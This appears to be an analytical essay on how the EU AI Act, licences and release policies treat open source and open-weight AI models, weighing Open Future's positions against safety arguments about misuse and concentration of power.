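The EU's AI Act excuses open source developers from some of its duties, so the label "open source" has legal consequences in Europe. In 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, Open Future tried to influence those duties by signing a position paper, EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*. The other signatories were Creative Commons, GitHub, Hugging Face and two groups that build AI in the open, EleutherAI and LAION. Only organisations signed, so the paper is evidence of Open Future's position rather than Tarkowski's, but he cited it with approval that August in his analysis of Llama 2.

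### Duties that grow with the model

The signatories objected to the European Parliament's draft, which gave developers of every foundation model (a large general model that people adapt to many tasks) the same long list of duties. Several of those duties were written as if every developer were a company with permanent staff. Developers would have needed a quality management system, run by people who knew both the law and the technology, and would have had to keep documentation for ten years. EleutherAI, by contrast, was an informal group of volunteers for almost three years before it became a legal entity.

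They proposed two tiers of rules instead. Every foundation model on the market or in service would have to meet requirements on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Stricter rules would apply only to models that companies deployed commercially or that passed a threshold that a new EU AI Office would set and revise.

The signatories also argued that openness makes oversight easier. Their example was Lensa, an app that turns people's photos into glamorous portraits and was producing sexualised images of women. The app used Stable Diffusion, and LAION had published the dataset behind that model, so a reporter could find images in it that encouraged this. But the signatories said openness was not enough and that AI also needs standards, oversight and clear liability for harm.

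Their proposal had a gap, because they also recommended that posting open source components in a public repository should not bring a developer under the Act at all. Read literally, this would exempt anyone who uploads a very powerful model for free from both tiers, although such releases worry safety advocates most. The signatories probably didn't intend this, since Keller later described the first tier as applying to all models.

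The Act as passed covers that case. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) sets out the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open source model | Systemic-risk model, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
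| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against cyberattack | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must release the model free of charge under a licence that lets people freely use, modify and redistribute it. Models capable enough to be classed as systemic-risk carry extra safety duties, and the Act presumes that this class includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The research group Epoch AI counted 25 models above that threshold in February 2025.

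Below that threshold, the Act requires less than the joint paper proposed, since the signatories wanted some risk assessment for every model on the market. Above it, the same duties apply to open and closed models, but two of those duties work poorly for open models. A company can look for serious incidents in its own service's records, but it can't see what people do with downloaded copies. And protecting the weights from theft achieves nothing once anyone can download them. Most of the protection for an open model therefore has to come from testing and reducing risks before release.

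The threshold also has a weakness. It is based on a count of training operations, so it may miss an ability that a distilled model can inherit without the computing that first produced it. Sieker and colleagues describe how DeepSeek distilled R1's reasoning ability into much smaller models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters against R1's 671 billion. Keller noted that critics doubted such purely technical thresholds, and he was glad that regulators could revise this one using other criteria.

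### Keller's objection to the exemption

Keller responded within days of the political deal on the Act, in Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023). He was pleased with the tiers, which resembled those in the joint paper, but objected to the exemption legislators had added to them. Any well-run open source project documents its work anyway, so an exemption from documentation mainly helps badly run ones. Open models could now "get away with being less transparent" than proprietary ones. Keller thought this would encourage open-washing, because a company could avoid basic disclosure by adopting an open licence while ignoring its spirit. He proposed limiting the exemption to finished AI systems and applying the tiers to the models they are built on.

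Legislators kept the exemption, but the incentive Keller described is probably modest. A company has to give its model away to qualify, which is a large sacrifice to avoid some paperwork. It must still publish a summary of its training data, which developers of open-weight models tend to be most secretive about. The more likely harm is that a developer who was going to release the weights anyway documents them less carefully. A hospital that builds on the model then knows less about its limits than a paying customer of a closed service would.

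On this point, Open Future asked for stricter treatment of open models than the law now gives them. That is consistent with Tarkowski's 2023 demand for norms on disclosing training data, though it was Keller who criticized the exemption.

### Use restrictions

Documentation describes a model, while use restrictions, such as those in Meta's acceptable-use policy, are meant to forbid certain uses of it. In his Llama 2 analysis for Open Future, Tarkowski compared the policy with "responsible AI licences", or RAIL, which are designed to reconcile open research with ethical limits. Although such terms break the existing open source standard, he called them "a potential addition to any updated standard".

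Meta's terms for Llama 2 require anyone who builds a system on the model to tell the system's users about its known dangers. This requirement interested Tarkowski because RAIL licences lacked it. He saw it as an attempt to govern systemic risks through a licence.

In practice, a licence only deters people who care about breaking it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* cites allegations that Meta's models were used in military applications that the licence prohibited. Criminal groups and hostile states have even less reason to obey. A company with an office, customers and a reputation has reason to comply if the licensor is willing to sue. Use restrictions are therefore better suited to the harms Tarkowski usually writes about, such as unfair decisions and commercial surveillance, than to engineered pathogens or cyberattacks.

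A developer who bans a list of uses will probably also lose the Act's exemption, which covers only licences that let people use a model freely.

Tarkowski thought Meta's example might significantly boost RAIL, but three years later Meta released Muse Glimmer under a licence with no forbidden uses. His co-authored work has also moved away from use restrictions. Sieker and colleagues count freedom from restrictive licences among the benefits of open source models. In *European Public AI Policy Brief*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) want public models to come with the freedom to use, study, modify and share them, which is hard to reconcile with banning some uses. Tarkowski may have changed his mind, or he may have set the idea aside when writing with others.

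### Making release depend on safety

If a licence can't stop someone determined to misuse a model, the developer's main remaining choice is whether to publish the weights at all. In *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the Centre for Future Generations proposes that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be reduced effectively, and not out of "ideology, precedent, or commercial pressure".

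The Centre's submission on the EU's open source strategy describes how this might work. Models with little capacity for harm would face few restrictions, and developers of more advanced ones would need progressively stronger evidence of safety. Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds. A developer might present a "safety case", a set of precise claims about a model's safety, each backed by evidence and argument. If a model was too risky for general release but useful for research, verified researchers could download it, or work with it in a closed environment without receiving the weights. UK Biobank controls access to sensitive medical data in a similar way.

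At present each developer decides for itself. The Centre points out that OpenAI delayed an open-weight release for extra safety testing, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba then released comparable models without presenting equivalent evaluations. One company's caution achieves little if another publishes something similar. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that restraint by developers of closed models likewise protects people only until open models catch up. The Centre cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models are about three months behind on average, so this may not take long.

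Plenty of evidence shows that AI helps attackers. CEPS reports that AI agents' success rate on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. It cites the EU's cybersecurity agency, which found AI-generated content in more than 80% of phishing campaigns against the EU. It also cites a large espionage campaign, uncovered by Anthropic, in which attackers used AI agents to break into major organisations.

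People can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but little of this evidence is about open weights. The phishing figure does not distinguish between open and closed models. The spies in Anthropic's case used Claude, a closed model, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. Running the model on its own servers did let Anthropic see what the spies were doing and ban their accounts, which no developer can do to someone running a downloaded copy. On biological weapons, the Centre's submission relies on experts' warnings rather than known cases. The lack of cases is weak reassurance because a single attack could be catastrophic, but it makes it hard to say where a threshold should be.

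The Centre wants European governments to use their purchasing, worth about €2 trillion a year, to support European developers of open-weight models. It fears that one serious incident could lead to restrictions that endanger openness altogether, much as accidents changed the rules for nuclear power and public attitudes towards it. That risk gives supporters of openness a reason to want safety conditions too.

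A European threshold would still not bind a developer in China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from, unless the developer wanted to sell in Europe. Even then, people could download the weights from somewhere else. The Centre for Future Generations accepts that some misuse is unavoidable and also wants society to become harder to attack. Its paper *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests, among other measures, stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help against misuse of any model, whoever released it.

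### Private control as a danger

Tarkowski's co-authored work puts more weight on the danger of leaving advanced AI in a few companies' hands. Sieker and colleagues argue that those companies then get the benefits while the public bears the risks. They report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that AI startups raised in 2023, and that much of the money in early funding rounds went back to those three firms to pay for computing. They also say that competition to build "superintelligence" attracts billions of dollars, often with little regard for safety. On this view, concentration is itself a safety problem, because keeping weights secret does not slow a race between the companies that hold them.

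An essay from Chatham House, a policy institute in London, makes the argument more bluntly. It calls concentration of power "a fundamental AI risk" that only wider access to AI and use of it can reduce. It says that policy debates largely ignore the problem and that DeepMind's classification of AI risks mentions it only indirectly.

Recent events support the worry about control. During the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's best models, the US government also persuaded OpenAI to hold back its latest release, according to Baker. She also cites a Reuters report that China might consider its own limits. If China restricted its developers, Europeans who had turned to Chinese open-weight models could keep their copies but might not get better ones.

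Releasing weights is not enough on its own, however, as *The Paradox of Open* would predict. Sieker and colleagues concede that open models reduce dependence on the dominant companies without ending market concentration. According to *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), which cites Tarkowski's work, frontier models are not pure public goods because people need computing power and energy to use them. Nobel and colleagues warn that adversaries can also use openness to save years of work and billions of dollars.

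There are also remedies other than wider access. Sieker and colleagues themselves describe a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy group, to regulate dominant AI companies like public utilities. The rules would make these companies treat all customers equally and could stop them from owning several connected parts of the industry. This would not require publishing anyone's weights, but a government would still need competent regulators and could not impose the rules on companies outside its reach.

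Sieker and colleagues also write in the white paper that early discussion of open source AI focused largely on safety risks, but that support for open models is growing, along with recognition that they could democratise AI development. This was a fair description of opinion in May 2025. Growing support isn't evidence that the risks had shrunk, though, and the models have become far more capable since.

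### A permanently open model near the frontier

The most ambitious proposal in Tarkowski's co-authored work is the white paper's "capstone model". In the preface, Sieker and Martin Hullin of the Bertelsmann Stiftung call for at least one such model to exist at all times. In January 2026 Tarkowski and Sieker expanded the idea into a family of European public models, which would be permanently open source, democratically governed and, if possible, at or near the frontier.

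They want a strong model partly because other developers can build on it. Sieker and colleagues note that people shared more than 500 variants of R1 within a week of its release. One came from the American company Perplexity, which retrained the model to undo Chinese censorship. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission. That freedom to change a model against its maker's wishes also worries the Centre.

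The white paper and the policy brief both came out before *Beyond the Binary*, so neither is a reply to it. Tarkowski and Sieker present dependence on foreign firms as a risk to Europe's autonomy, democratic decision-making and social model. Open Future's summary of their brief contains no safety condition for releasing the public models. It includes a recommendation that governments should be willing to identify cases where AI is not an appropriate solution, but this concerns the use of AI rather than the release of weights.

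A promise of permanent openness is hard to reconcile with a rule that models be released only if they are safe. The public models would have to become more capable each year to stay near the frontier, and one might eventually fail its safety assessment. The government would then have to withhold it or publish it anyway. Democratic governance could help with that decision but could not reverse a release. A model near the frontier would also probably exceed the AI Act's threshold, so its developer would have to assess and reduce systemic risks even if the model served a public purpose.

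One possible compromise is to keep the public model slightly behind the best closed ones and release each version after researchers have had time to study comparable systems. The delay would matter little to most schools and hospitals, but more to a government that wanted full independence from the leading companies.

### Why openness does not measure danger

Like the gradient of publicness, the measures of openness that Tarkowski favours don't show whether a model is safe to release. This is a criticism of using them to judge safety, and Tarkowski doesn't make it himself. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights and enough computing power to run it. The training data, logs and checkpoints are useful mainly to people who want to study or reproduce it. OLMo 2 is much more open than DeepSeek-R1, but a criminal would choose whichever was better at the task. A small, fully open source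 model may be harmless, while a far more capable one could be dangerous even if its developer published only the weights.

This partly helps Tarkowski's case. Once a developer has decided to publish the weights, adding the data and code usually gives outsiders much more to examine without helping misusers much. Safety is therefore a poor excuse for a company to hide how it trained a powerful model whose weights it releases. But this reasoning doesn't support publishing the weights in the first place.

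The Centre points out that in fields such as biosecurity, the specialised datasets needed to adapt a model for dangerous purposes are often harder to obtain than the model. It suggests that governments might control those datasets as well as the release of models. Requiring developers to publish all their training data could make a model more dangerous if the data included such datasets.

Tarkowski's work on data allows for such limits. Sieker and colleagues propose public data commons, in which a trusted institution keeps some datasets open and controls access to others. They designed these controls to protect personal data and stop companies from exploiting communities' data, but the same institution could also withhold data that would help someone make a pathogen.
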